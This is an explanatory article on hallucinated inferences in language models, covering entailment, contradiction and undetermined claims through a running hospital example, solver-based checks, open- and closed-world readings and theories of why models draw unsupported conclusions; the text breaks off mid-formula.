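# Hallucinated inferences: unsupported conclusions in language models' logical reasoning and the formal checks that expose them

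## What counts as a hallucinated inference

A large language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives. People use these programs to draw conclusions as well as to write. For example, a user might supply a lease, a set of eligibility rules or a patient's notes and ask what follows. A hallucinated inference occurs when the model answers, in its usual confident tone, with a conclusion that the supplied statements rule out or leave open. To catch one, a checker needs only those statements and a rule for what follows from them, whereas catching a more familiar hallucination, such as an invented court case, means searching the law reports.

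### Premises and what follows from them

Premises are the statements a reasoner is told to take as given. Take four of them, about the staff of a hospital:

- Every registered nurse is a clinician.
- No clinician is a contractor.
- Every contractor is paid hourly.
- Mara is a registered nurse.

Premises *entail* a claim, or support it, when the claim is true in every situation in which all the premises are true. These four entail that Mara is a clinician, and therefore that she is not a contractor. Premises *contradict* a claim when it is false in every such situation, as these contradict "Mara is a contractor". Any other claim is *undetermined*, meaning it is true in some situations that fit the premises and false in others. "Mara is paid hourly" is undetermined because all four premises could hold whether she was paid by the hour or drew a monthly salary.

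The hospital with the timesheet is a countermodel to "Mara is not paid hourly", a situation in which the premises are true and the claim is false. One countermodel is enough to show that a claim does not follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* traces the modern form of this test to the logician Alfred Tarski in 1936. An argument is *valid* when its premises entail its conclusion, or equivalently when it has no countermodel. Once someone has written the premises as formulas, a program called a solver can search for countermodels.

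Validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example: if all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, then all toasters are time-travel devices. The argument is valid even though every line is absurd. Mara's case is less absurd, but the premise "no clinician is a contractor" is still false of hospitals in general, since many nurses work on contract through agencies. "Mara is a contractor" is therefore quite plausible, in the sense that it fits what people believe about the world, even though the premises contradict it.

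Premises can also make a claim likely without entailing it. If all swans observed so far have been white, it is reasonable to expect the next one to be white, but it may still be black. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to distinguish inductive from deductive support. Similarly, if the hospital's records showed that nine in ten nurses draw a salary, the claim that Mara draws one would be likely but still undetermined.

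Suppose someone adds "Mara is a contractor" from the payroll file. The five statements now can't all be true, so the premises are *inconsistent*. In classical logic, premises entail a claim when no situation makes all the premises true and the claim false. No situation makes inconsistent premises all true, so they entail every claim. A checker that looked only for entailment would therefore approve "Mara is paid hourly", "Mara is not paid hourly", and claims that have nothing to do with her.

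### Five ways to get Mara wrong

The plainest mistake is to state a contradicted claim, "Mara is a contractor".

"Mara is not paid hourly" is harder to spot because a plausible-looking argument leads to it: every contractor is paid hourly; Mara is not a contractor; so she is not paid hourly. Both premises are fine, but the inference commits the fallacy of denying the antecedent, because it treats a rule about contractors as if it also determined how everyone else is paid. A model could correctly mention the conclusion as a possibility, but stating it as fact is a mistake.

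A model can also reach much the same conclusion by a valid step from a generalization nobody supplied, as in "nurses are salaried, so Mara is salaried". This generalization is shaky, since many hospital nurses are paid by the hour, but even a true one would be an imported premise. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, records unsupported premises separately from invalid inferences because the first call for checking the premise's source and the second for correcting the step. The distinction is usable but not sharp. When two laboratory members independently labeled 48 written chains of reasoning, their agreement was 0.65 for unsupported premises and 0.73 for invalid inferences (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

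Another error is false caution, as when a model says "we cannot know whether Mara is a contractor" although the premises settle the question in two short steps. The statement is false, however modest it sounds. It is not a hallucinated inference, because the model has failed to draw a conclusion rather than drawn a bad one. A test should still count it, because a test that penalized only overclaiming would give full marks to a model that answered "unknown" to everything.

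Finally, a model can reach a correct conclusion for a bad reason. It may say, "Mara is a clinician, because all clinicians are nurses". The premises entail that Mara is a clinician, but the stated reason fails in two ways. First, it reverses the premise that every registered nurse is a clinician, and the reversed rule is undetermined, since the hospital may also employ doctors. Second, even if all clinicians were nurses, it would not follow that Mara, being a nurse, is a clinician. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument of the same form: all popes reside at the Vatican, John Paul II resides at the Vatican, and therefore John Paul II is a pope. The argument is invalid even though every line was true when it was written.

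The clinician answer passes a check of its conclusion but not of its reason. If the model claims that the premises establish "all clinicians are nurses", that claim is a hallucinated inference, even though the answer is correct. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) object on these grounds to tests that grade only final answers. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, they require models to write proofs that a program can check.

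### Definitions of hallucination

The term "hallucination" entered language model research through machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the source sentence, and then spread to summaries containing material absent from the source. A 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues drew the now-standard distinction between *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the source, and *extrinsic* ones, which add something the source neither supports nor contradicts. With the four premises as the source, "Mara is a contractor" is intrinsic and "Mara is not paid hourly" is extrinsic. *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?* (2023) applied the idea to logic tests, counting as hallucination any use of facts that contradict the context or that the context does not verify.

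The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have since changed. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that HalluLens, a set of tests from 2025, calls a response intrinsic when the information supplied with the question does not support it, and extrinsic when the model's training data does not. By these definitions, both claims about Mara are intrinsic. A reported rate of "extrinsic hallucination" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

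Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, tried to rebuild the older distinction from a single relation, "follows from". For a program that turns a database record into a sentence, the test is whether the sentence follows from the record and whether the record follows from the sentence. Suppose the record describes a cheap Italian restaurant. "An Italian restaurant" is too weak, because it follows from the record but the record does not follow from it. "An affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant" is too strong. "A vegetarian restaurant" is independent of the record, because neither follows from the other, and "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" contradicts it. Ji and colleagues' definition puts the too-strong sentence and the independent one in the same category.

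Only part of this scheme applies to reasoning. "Mara is a clinician" is too weak by van Deemter's test, but a conclusion isn't expected to restate all its premises, and van Deemter applies the full scheme only where the task is to express everything in the input. For inference, the remaining questions are whether the conclusion follows and, if it doesn't, whether its negation does. "Mara is a contractor" contradicts the premises, while "Mara is not paid hourly" neither follows from them nor contradicts them. These questions don't cover false caution, because "we cannot know" is a claim about the premises rather than about Mara.

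All of this takes for granted that the premises are the standard. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, first posted in December 2025, argue that nobody should allege a hallucination without naming the standard. Their example is a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarization would call that a hallucination, since it contradicts the passage; someone who works on general question answering might not. The proposal is to specify three things in advance:

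- a reference world, which fixes what counts as true;
- a view, which fixes how much of that world the model can see;
- a conflict policy, which fixes which source wins when two disagree.

Each claim in the output then comes out true, false or unknown, and the output hallucinates if at least one claim is false.

In the Mara example, the reference world consists of the situations that fit the four premises. The model is given all four, and they override general knowledge about nurses. If general knowledge took precedence instead, "no clinician is a contractor" would be rejected, and "Mara is a contractor" would change from false to unknown.

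The definition has a gap that matters for inference. "Mara is not paid hourly" is unknown, so under the definition a model that flatly asserts it does not hallucinate. Liu and colleagues are inconsistent about this, since they also write that a model can hallucinate by making overconfident statements from partial information. The simplest repair is to test the claim that the sentence follows from the premises. "It follows from the premises that Mara is not paid hourly" is false, and a model asserts it when it presents "Mara is not paid hourly" as a conclusion. The same change catches a model that wrongly treats a settled question as open, because "the premises leave open whether Mara is a contractor" is also false.

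Other recent definitions avoid the gap by requiring support instead of truth. Yu and colleagues count any content as hallucination if it lacks support under the task's stated frame of reference, which includes undetermined claims. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, use "reasoning hallucination" for output that looks logically valid but contains unsupported inferences or misused premises, even when the final answer is plausible. This covers the clinician example, where the conclusion is right but the reason is wrong. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) is more permissive. It explicitly distinguishes "logic-based hallucination" from formal logical error, because ordinary reasoning also draws on context and implicit assumptions. Under this definition, "nurses are salaried" might well not count as a hallucination.

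### Entailment, contradiction, neutral

Computational linguists have long used their own three-way classification. In natural-language inference, a person or program reads a premise and a second sentence, the hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Arkoudas and Batzoglou trace the task to a public contest in 2005 and the three-way version to the contest's fourth round in 2008. These labels correspond only roughly to entailed, contradicted and undetermined, because the people who assigned them followed looser instructions than a logician would give.

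*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known collection of inference examples, which contains 570,152 sentence pairs. Crowd workers saw the caption of a photograph but not the photograph. Using "only the caption and what you know about the world", each worker wrote one caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the sample answers described animals outdoors (true), puppies running to catch a stick (possible) and pets sitting on a couch (false).

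A strict logician would object to two of these. The conclusion that there are animals outdoors follows only if dogs are animals and the field is outdoors, and the caption states neither. The sentence about pets on a couch contradicts the caption only if the pets are the same dogs at the same moment. Bowman and colleagues knew about this second problem. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "a boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other only if they are about the same boat. They reduced the ambiguity by having both sentences in each pair describe a single photo.

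The label an inference gets also depends on how "entailment" is defined. The annotation guide in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reserves the label for a hypothesis that is definitely true given the premise, while *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) instructs its model judge to use it when the hypothesis is "most likely true". "Mara is not paid hourly" is neutral under the first definition, but its label under the second depends on the judge's assumptions about nurses' pay.

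Everyday entailment is also looser than formal entailment because much of what readers infer depends on word meanings and conversational habits. Arkoudas and Batzoglou separate three cases. "Tom is tall and thin" *formally* entails "Tom is tall", whatever "tall" and "thin" mean. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only *semantically*, once the meanings of the words are fixed. "Some students managed to pass the exam" only suggests that some failed, though annotators may well label that as entailment. The step from "Mara is salaried" to "Mara is not paid hourly" is semantic at best, so a formal check would need the further premise that nobody salaried is paid hourly.

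*Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) makes a different distinction, between explicit entailment, which follows from wording and grammar, and implied entailment, which needs a further mental step. It puts the implied share at about 9% in Bowman and colleagues' collection and 16% in another called ANLI. An implied entailment can still be strict, because the category includes logical reasoning as well as world knowledge and conversational hints. "Mara is not a contractor" would be an example of a strict entailment in this category.

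Whether looseness is a fault depends on the purpose. The linguist Christopher Manning argued in 2006 that the standard should be what an alert, reasonably informed person would be happy to infer, and expressly not what a specialist in semantics would allow. That standard suits a search engine or a summary. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call it "entailment by democracy" and object that people share systematic fallacies, so a model could score well by reproducing them. Denying the antecedent may be one of these fallacies. If most readers would conclude that Mara is not paid hourly, a majority label would mark that invalid inference as correct.

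Annotators agree least on the neutral label. When Bowman and colleagues had about 57,000 pairs relabeled, agreement (again on a scale where 1 is perfect) was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) attributes the persistent disagreement to the range of cases the label covers, from sentences on unrelated topics to hypotheses that are merely more specific than the premise. For example, "Mara owns a cat" and "Mara is not paid hourly" are both neutral, but only the second is a conclusion anyone would be tempted to draw.

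In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) compared the two standards on real contracts. They re-annotated 400 labeled examples from a collection of 607 non-disclosure agreements under the strict definition, by which a hypothesis is entailed only if the premise cannot be true while the hypothesis is false. Seventy-one labels changed from entailment to neutral and 18 from contradiction to neutral, while only 14 changed from neutral to entailment and 4 from neutral to contradiction. Even under the strict definition, the two annotators agreed on only 81% of cases, and they mostly disagreed over whether a hypothesis was entailed or neutral.

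The missing piece is usually an unstated assumption, as one of their examples shows. A clause lets the recipient use confidential information solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed. The proposed conclusion is that the recipient may not use the information for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. Wang and colleagues label the pair neutral, because the inference assumes that the agreement itself defines the purpose of disclosure. Many readers would make that assumption and accept the conclusion. If it is written down as a premise, the conclusion also passes the strict test, and anyone who doubts the conclusion can see which sentence to dispute.

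## How a solver decides whether a claim is supported, contradicted or undetermined

Once people have agreed on the premises, including the unstated ones, and someone has written them as formulas, a solver can classify any claim with two tests. It first adds the claim to the premises and checks whether all the formulas can be true together, that is, whether they are consistent. It then takes the claim out, adds the claim's negation instead, and checks again. The two results give the verdict:

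| Premises plus the claim | Premises plus its negation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| consistent | inconsistent | entailed |
| inconsistent | consistent | contradicted |
| consistent | consistent | undetermined |
| inconsistent | inconsistent | the premises are inconsistent |

*When Corrective Hints Hurt* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) gives a short algorithm for deciding whether a claim is supported, contradicted or undetermined, and uses it to compute the answer key for a test of GPT-5.4.

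The procedure follows from the definition of entailment. In a countermodel, the premises and the claim's negation are all true, so if the second test shows that they are inconsistent, there is no countermodel and the claim follows. The bottom row holds because, in classical logic, in every situation a claim is either true or false. Any situation that fits the premises would therefore make one of the two tests come out consistent, so if both come out inconsistent, no situation fits the premises.

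### The tests applied to Mara

In formulas, the four hospital premises are:

1. ∀x (Nurse(x) → Clinician(x))
2. ∀x (Clinician(x) → ¬Contractor(x))
3. ∀x (Contractor(x) → Hourly(x))
4. Nurse(Mara)

Here ∀x means "for every x", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not".

The claim "Mara is a clinician" is consistent with the premises. For the second test, the solver adds ¬Clinician(Mara) to the premises. Formulas 1 and 4 together imply Clinician(Mara), so the resulting set is inconsistent and the claim is entailed.

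For "Mara is a contractor", the first test fails. Formulas 1 and 4 imply that Mara is a clinician, and formula 2 then gives ¬Contractor(Mara), which contradicts the added claim. The claim's negation is consistent with the formulas, so the claim is contradicted.

"Mara is paid hourly" passes both tests, and two very small situations show why:

- Mara is the only person in the hospital. She is a nurse and a clinician, she is not a contractor, and she is paid hourly.
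- Everything is the same except that she is not paid hourly.

All four formulas are true in both situations. Formula 3 is true because neither hospital has any contractors, so a rule about contractors has no exceptions there. Adding an hourly-paid contractor called Theo to both hospitals would not change the verdict. The second situation is a countermodel to "Mara is paid hourly" and the first is a countermodel to "Mara is not paid hourly", so neither claim follows.

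If the payroll entry is added as a fifth formula, Contractor(Mara), both tests of the hourly-pay claim return "inconsistent", because formulas 1, 2, 4 and 5 already contradict each other without the claim. Any other claim would get the same two results, which is why the second test is not enough on its own.

### What comes back with a verdict

Most solvers can also supply grounds for their verdicts, since a verdict alone is hard to dispute or learn from. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026) specifies a language that many solvers share. A solver that follows it returns one of three results from a consistency check: "sat" (it has found a situation that makes every formula true), "unsat" (it has established that none exists) or "unknown" (its search was inconclusive). After "sat", the user can request that situation, called a model. When the formulas are the premises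 and the negated claim, the model is a countermodel.

After the solver returns "unsat", the user can ask for an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the formulas that is inconsistent on its own. For "Mara is not a contractor", the second test adds Contractor(Mara), and the core consists of that formula and formulas 1, 2 and 4. Formula 3, about hourly pay, is not in the core. A reviewer can see that the verdict depends on the rule that no clinician is a contractor, and would have to be reconsidered if the hospital dropped that rule.

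Some solvers also produce a proof. *SMT Solver Outputs*, part of the guide to the widely used solver cvc5, gives a textbook example with three formulas, which state that all humans are mortal, that Socrates is human and, as the negated claim, that Socrates is not mortal. The unsatisfiable core contains all three. The proof applies the general rule to Socrates and derives a contradiction in small steps, naming the rule used in each so that a second program can recheck it.

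An unsatisfiable core need not be minimal, so it can include a premise that isn't needed for the contradiction. Under the SMT-LIB standard, it also lists only formulas that the user has labeled, so an unlabeled rule can contribute to the contradiction without appearing in the core.

Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used a more laborious method to find the needed premises. Their entry in a contest on syllogisms (arguments with two premises of the form "all X are Y", "some X are Y" and so on) removed each premise in turn, used a theorem prover to check whether the conclusion still followed, and counted the premise as relevant if it didn't. On their own validation data, this scored 88 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and superfluous premises. A small language model, Qwen3 4B, scored 73 when it picked the premises from the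 same formulas. The method can miss relevant premises when either of two would be enough on its own, because the conclusion still follows after removing just one.

Many theorem provers run only the second test, so their verdicts don't distinguish contradicted claims from undetermined ones. TPTP's *SZS Ontology*, a standard vocabulary for reporting provers' results, has a separate name for each of the four outcomes in the table, but for everyday use it recommends a shorter list of Theorem, CounterSatisfiable and ContradictoryAxioms. CounterSatisfiable means that some situation makes the premises true and the claim false. It applies both to "Mara is a contractor", which the premises rule out, and to "Mara is paid hourly", which they leave open. Reading CounterSatisfiable as "false" therefore misclassifies undetermined claims as contradicted.

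### Negating the claim

Suppose the solver has already tested "Mara is a contractor" and a user now asks about "Mara is not a contractor". The first test adds ¬Contractor(Mara), and the second adds its negation, which is equivalent to Contractor(Mara). These are the same two tests in the opposite order, so the solver doesn't need to run them again. If the original claim was entailed, its negation is contradicted, and if the original was contradicted, its negation is entailed. If both tests came out consistent, the original claim and its negation are both undetermined.

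Checking this rule can catch some errors without a solver. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that asks a language model about a claim and its negation separately, then asks follow-up questions if the answers break the rule or are both "unknown". The models were told to answer without writing out any reasoning. On 204 examples from FOLIO, a collection of short stories with logical formulas attached, accuracy rose from 63.7% to 68.1% for GPT-5.2 and from 42.2% to 49.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

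The gains are modest partly because a model can obey the rule and still be wrong, for example by answering "unknown" to every question. Pressing the models to commit also increased the number of undetermined claims to which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly gave a definite answer, from 13 to 21.

The rule applies only to the negation of the whole claim. The negation of "every clinician is paid hourly" is "at least one clinician is not paid hourly". "No clinician is paid hourly" is a different claim, and in a hospital with one hourly and one salaried clinician, both it and the original are false. In English, it is often unclear how much of a sentence "not" covers. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by working with formulas, where a single symbol negates the entire claim.

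### Open and closed worlds

The four premises don't mention how Mara is paid, and the tests treated the matter as undetermined, which is the open-world reading. On a closed-world reading, any basic fact that doesn't follow from the premises counts as false. People read a departures board this way. If it lists no flight to Oslo this afternoon, they conclude there isn't one.

On a closed-world reading of the hospital premises, "Mara is paid hourly" is false because nothing on the list leads to it, so "Mara is not paid hourly" is supported. On an open-world reading, it is a fallacy to infer that she is not paid hourly from the fact that she is not a contractor. The inference becomes sound if the list includes every ground on which the hospital pays by the hour. Some readers who accept the inference may be assuming that the list is complete, and with a real payroll manual they might be right.

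Closed-world conclusions are provisional. If a later record shows that Mara is paid hourly, the solver must withdraw the earlier conclusion. On the open-world reading, a new premise can only rule out situations. It can settle an undetermined claim or make the premises inconsistent, but it can't make an entailed claim undetermined.

An explicit premise can also close off one matter at a time. Qi and colleagues give the example of an ontology, a formal set of statements about a domain, in which a VIP is a customer who has spent more than 1,000. One customer has a recorded spend of 500. On the open-world reading, this alone doesn't show that she is not a VIP, because she might have a second, unrecorded spend of 1,500. If the ontology declares spending a *functional* property, meaning that each customer has at most one value for it, the 500 excludes any other figure and the premises contradict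 the claim that she is a VIP. Declaring two classes disjoint has a similar effect. Formula 2 does this for clinicians and contractors, which is why the premises can rule out "Mara is a contractor" even though this isn't stated directly in any of them.

### Does "every" imply "some"?

Another argument about the hospital has two premises, that every contractor is paid hourly and that every contractor works through an agency. It concludes that at least one person who works through an agency is paid hourly. The premises in formulas are ∀x (Contractor(x) → Hourly(x)) and ∀x (Contractor(x) → Agency(x)). The conclusion is ∃x (Hourly(x) ∧ Agency(x)), where ∃x means "there is at least one x" and ∧ means "and".

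A solver rejects this argument, though most people would accept it. The solver returns a countermodel in which the hospital has no contractors and pays nobody by the hour. Both premises are true there, in the same way that formula 3 was true in the hospital where Mara was alone, but the conclusion is false. The argument also needs the premise ∃x Contractor(x), "there is at least one contractor".

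If "every" carries that premise, logicians say it has *existential import*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* reports that most English speakers take "every S is P" to require that some Ss exist, and that Aristotle's logic counts this pattern of argument, known as Darapti, as valid. It suggests that anyone who wants the everyday reading add the existence statement to the formula.

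Traditional logic accepts 24 forms of syllogism and modern logic accepts only 15 of them, so the choice between the two readings changes the verdict on nine forms. *A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on instances of all 24, after asking them to consider whether each term was empty. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 accepted every instance of the 15 and rejected every instance of the other nine, so it scored 100% on the modern reading and 62.5% on the traditional one. On the English syllogisms, Llama 3.3 70B accepted nearly every instance, and scored about 99% on the traditional reading and 63% on the modern one.

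Zang and colleagues describe the modern pattern as a move toward rigor. Consistency seems a better test of rigor than which reading a model adopts, since either reading is exact once stated. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was inconsistent in English. It followed the modern reading when the subject of the conclusion was something that exists, but for things that don't exist, such as unicorns, it followed the traditional reading and so was readier to infer that they exist.

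Test designers therefore have to state which convention they use. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) assumes that every term has at least one member and notes that some of its labels would otherwise differ. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) makes the same assumption, so it counts 27 of the 64 possible pairs of premises as having a valid conclusion. Kartáč and colleagues had to add the existence statements by hand because the contest used the traditional reading and their prover, Prover9, did not.

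The way someone sets up the formulas can also introduce the assumption unnoticed. In SMT-LIB, every *sort*, or type of object, has at least one member. If being a contractor is a property that people may or may not have, as in formula 3, the solver rejects the agency argument. If "contractor" is a sort of its own, the same solver accepts the argument, because at least one contractor must then exist.

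### Reasoning from inconsistent premises

With the payroll entry added, the hospital premises entail both that Mara is a contractor and that she is not. Any statement then follows in two ordinary-looking steps. For example, Mara is a contractor, so either Mara is a contractor or the hospital is on the moon. But Mara is not a contractor, so the hospital is on the moon. Logicians call this *explosion*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic*, critics object that deriving an arbitrary statement from a contradiction doesn't seem like reasoning. Logics that block explosion are called paraconsistent.

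The best known of these comes from the logician Nuel Belnap, whose *How a computer should think* (1977) was about a machine that answers questions from sources that may disagree. It gives a statement one of four values:

- true, if at least one source asserts it and none denies it;
- false, if at least one source denies it and none asserts it;
- both, if some source asserts it and some source denies it;
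- neither, if no source has anything on it.

Suppose payroll lists Mara as a contractor, the staff register records that she is not one, and neither mentions parking. Belnap's logic gives "Mara is a contractor" the value "both" and "Mara has a parking space" the value "neither", so the conflict over her contractor status does not affect the parking claim. The two-test procedure also has four outcomes, but its fourth applies to the whole set of premises, so every claim tested against that set receives it.

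Belnap's logic avoids the conclusion about the hospital on the moon by rejecting the second step of the argument. If "Mara is a contractor" is both true and false, its being false no longer rules it out as the true half of "either … or". But people use this step all the time, as when they know the keys are in the bag or the coat, find that they are not in the coat, and look in the bag. If formula 3 means only that each person either is not a contractor or is paid hourly, then in Belnap's logic formula 3 and "Mara is a contractor" no longer imply that Mara is paid hourly.

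Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, built a reasoner on Belnap's idea, with a language model as the source. The model judges each basic statement twice, once for whether it can verify the statement and once for whether it can refute it. It could do neither for "America was discovered in 1492", since the answer depends on whether one counts the people who were already there. In a medication-safety knowledge base with 228 asserted and 712 inferred statements, the reasoner found 92 contradictions, including inferences that opioids are not addictive and that beta-blockers are safe in asthma. None spread to the rest of the knowledge base. The guarantees cover only the logic, so the reasoner uses a mistaken judgment by the language model just as it would a correct one.

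Repair is often simpler when there are few premises. In Mara's case, the core contains formulas 1, 2, 4 and 5, and someone at the hospital can check whether the payroll entry is wrong or the rule about contractors has exceptions.

### Which logic, and whether an answer is guaranteed

How much a logic can express affects whether a solver is certain to reach a verdict. *Propositional logic* treats whole statements as units and joins them with "and", "or", "not" and "if". Mara's case can be written in this logic by replacing each general rule with its instance for her, such as "if Mara is a nurse, she is a clinician". That leaves four statements (nurse, clinician, contractor and hourly), which can be true or false in 16 combinations. Only two combinations satisfy the premises, the same two situations described earlier. Clinician is true in both, contractor is false in both, and hourly is true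 in only one.

A solver always reaches a verdict because there are finitely many combinations to check. Each new statement doubles that number, so 30 statements give more than a billion combinations, though practical solvers rarely need to check them all. A bigger drawback is that propositional logic cannot express a rule about all nurses at once, so a hospital with a thousand staff needs a thousand copies of every rule.

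*Description logics* add classes, individuals and relations between them. They can express "every ward has at least one charge nurse", and they underlie OWL, the standard language for ontologies on the web. Monti, Kutz and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Accuracy of Black-Box Language Models with Ontologies*, recommend them for checking language models' answers because their reasoning problems are usually *decidable*, meaning that some program always finishes with the right answer. To achieve this, description logics restrict their grammar. The usual ones cannot define the class of employees who work on the same ward as their manager, because the definition has to link employee, manager and ward in a loop. Even when an answer is guaranteed, finding it can take a very long time on a large ontology.

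*Satisfiability modulo theories*, the SMT in SMT-LIB, adds built-in knowledge of subjects such as arithmetic. If an agency nurse works 38 hours at $45 an hour, and any payment above $1,500 needs approval, an SMT solver can conclude that this payment needs approval without any premises about multiplication. The solver is guaranteed to finish for sums and comparisons that don't use "every" or "some" and don't multiply two unknown quantities together. Adding general rules often removes this guarantee.

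*Full first-order logic* allows statements about "every" or "some" individual, with any relations between individuals. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed independently in 1936 that no program can decide entailment for all of it. If the premises entail or contradict a claim, a systematic search will eventually find a proof of the claim or of its negation. If the claim is undetermined, the search may go on forever, so a solver can't always return "undetermined", the verdict most useful for exposing an overconfident conclusion.

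In practice, a solver can often show that a claim is undetermined by searching for small countermodels. The hospital formulas belong to a simple fragment of first-order logic, with one-place properties such as "nurse" and no relations between people, for which a verdict is guaranteed. Adding relations can make the search fail. Consider the claim that someone in a company reports to himself, given two premises: everyone reports to someone, and if A reports to B and B reports to C, then A reports to C. The claim follows if the company has finitely many people, because a chain of reporting must eventually return to a person already in it. In an infinite company, the chain could continue forever without repeating anyone. The claim is therefore undetermined, but its only countermodels are infinite, so a program that tries companies of one person, then two, then three will never find one. TPTP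 has a separate label, FiniteTheorem, for claims that hold in every finite situation that fits the premises. That answer is more useful for a real company, but a user gets it only by asking for it.

### When the solver gives up

An undetermined verdict means that the premises are compatible with both the claim and its negation, whereas a solver that runs out of time gives no verdict on the claim. The two are easy to confuse because "unknown" is used for both. Qi and colleagues and the FOLIO collection use it for undetermined claims, but in SMT-LIB it is the response of a solver whose search was inconclusive. According to the cvc5 guide, the solver's method may not cover every problem of that kind, or the solver may have reached a limit on time or memory. Language models can also be overcautious, answering "unknown" when the premises settle the claim.

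TPTP counts NoConsequence, its name for an undetermined claim, as a successful outcome. It lists Timeout and GaveUp separately, as reasons for having no result.

Software built on a solver can easily confuse "unknown" with "sat". The SMT-LIB standard, by Barrett and colleagues, lets a user request a model after either answer, but requires the model to satisfy the formulas only after "sat". A checker that displayed any model the solver returned might therefore present a countermodel in which one of the premises is false.

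If one of the two tests is inconclusive, the other can still narrow the answer. Suppose the solver finds that the premises are consistent with a claim's negation but can't determine whether they are consistent with the claim itself. The claim might be contradicted or undetermined, but it isn't entailed, so a language model that presented it as a conclusion made an error. If instead the solver finds that the premises are consistent with the claim but can't determine whether they are consistent with its negation, the claim might be entailed or undetermined. A checker that recorded it as undetermined could mark correct reasoning as an error.

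## Theories of why models draw unsupported conclusions

A solver can show that "Mara is not paid hourly" doesn't follow from the hospital premises, but not why a language model would say it does. Researchers have proposed three main explanations: training teaches models to produce likely text, whether or not it is valid; a familiar association can outweigh the premise that should decide the question; and the usual tests give more credit for a lucky guess than for "I don't know". All three could be true, but they predict different mistakes.

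### Training on likely text

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which produces a *base model*. Post-training then teaches the base model to follow instructions, using examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers and, in many recent models, rewards for reaching a correct result.

Pretraining favors valid conclusions only to the extent that they are common in the training text. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that even good textbooks contain bad reasoning, because they include typical mistakes as warnings. A base model given an exam question might therefore continue with a wrong answer and an explanation of the error.

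A model can also reach a valid conclusion by accident. Chan and colleagues describe two copying habits that earlier research had found in base models. One picks out the name that has appeared only once, and the other repeats whatever followed a word the last time it appeared. Suppose a model with only these habits receives the text "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". Ann's name has appeared twice and Sam's once, so the model writes "Sam", and then "made dinner", because those words followed "Sam" before. The conclusion is valid. If the second sentence is "Sam made dinner" instead, the same habits produce "Ann had lunch". That does not follow, since Sam may cook whether or not Ann has eaten, and inferring it is a fallacy called *affirming the consequent*.

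To look for the pattern in real models, Chan and colleagues combined 20 pairs of names with 380 pairs of actions to make 7,600 valid prompts, then changed the second premise of each to make a matching invalid prompt. They ran 13 base models from the Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and counted how often the output began with the exact sentence that the copying habits would produce. Most of the models produced it for most prompts of both kinds. The smallest Gemma model did so much less often on the invalid prompts, but not because it detected the fallacy. Models that missed the target sentence tended to produce garbled versions of it, such as "Ann had dinner".

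The experiment compared only the models' outputs, so it doesn't show that the copying habits were responsible. A model that had learned the fallacy from people's writing would give much the same results. A sharper test would use "Sam did not make dinner" as the second premise. The copying habits would still produce "Ann had lunch", but few people would write that because the premises now contradict it.

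Chan and colleagues also argue that findings about base models may not apply to models with post-training. A base model is trained to continue text, so it can write an invalid conclusion without failing at its task. Post-training changes that task by using examples of successful answers, adding special markers to indicate that a reply to a user comes next, and in some cases rewarding only correct results. The August 2025 version of GPT-5, whose judgments matched modern logic on every syllogism in Zang and colleagues' test, can't have been using a rule that ignores logical form. The distinction between base and post-trained models is less clear now that developers mix questions with worked answers into pretraining text. Still, if the training objective fully explained invalid conclusions, they should become much rarer as post-training puts more weight on correctness.

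A mathematical argument reaches a related conclusion without assuming any flawed text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that pretraining leads to errors even if the training text contains none. Their proof links producing answers to an easier task, telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Imagine a pool of answers, half of them correct and half random mistakes, and use the model as a judge by accepting every answer to which it assigns more than some fixed probability. For questions with C options, one of them correct, the result is:

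error rate ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × (lowest misjudgment rate that any model of that type can achieve)

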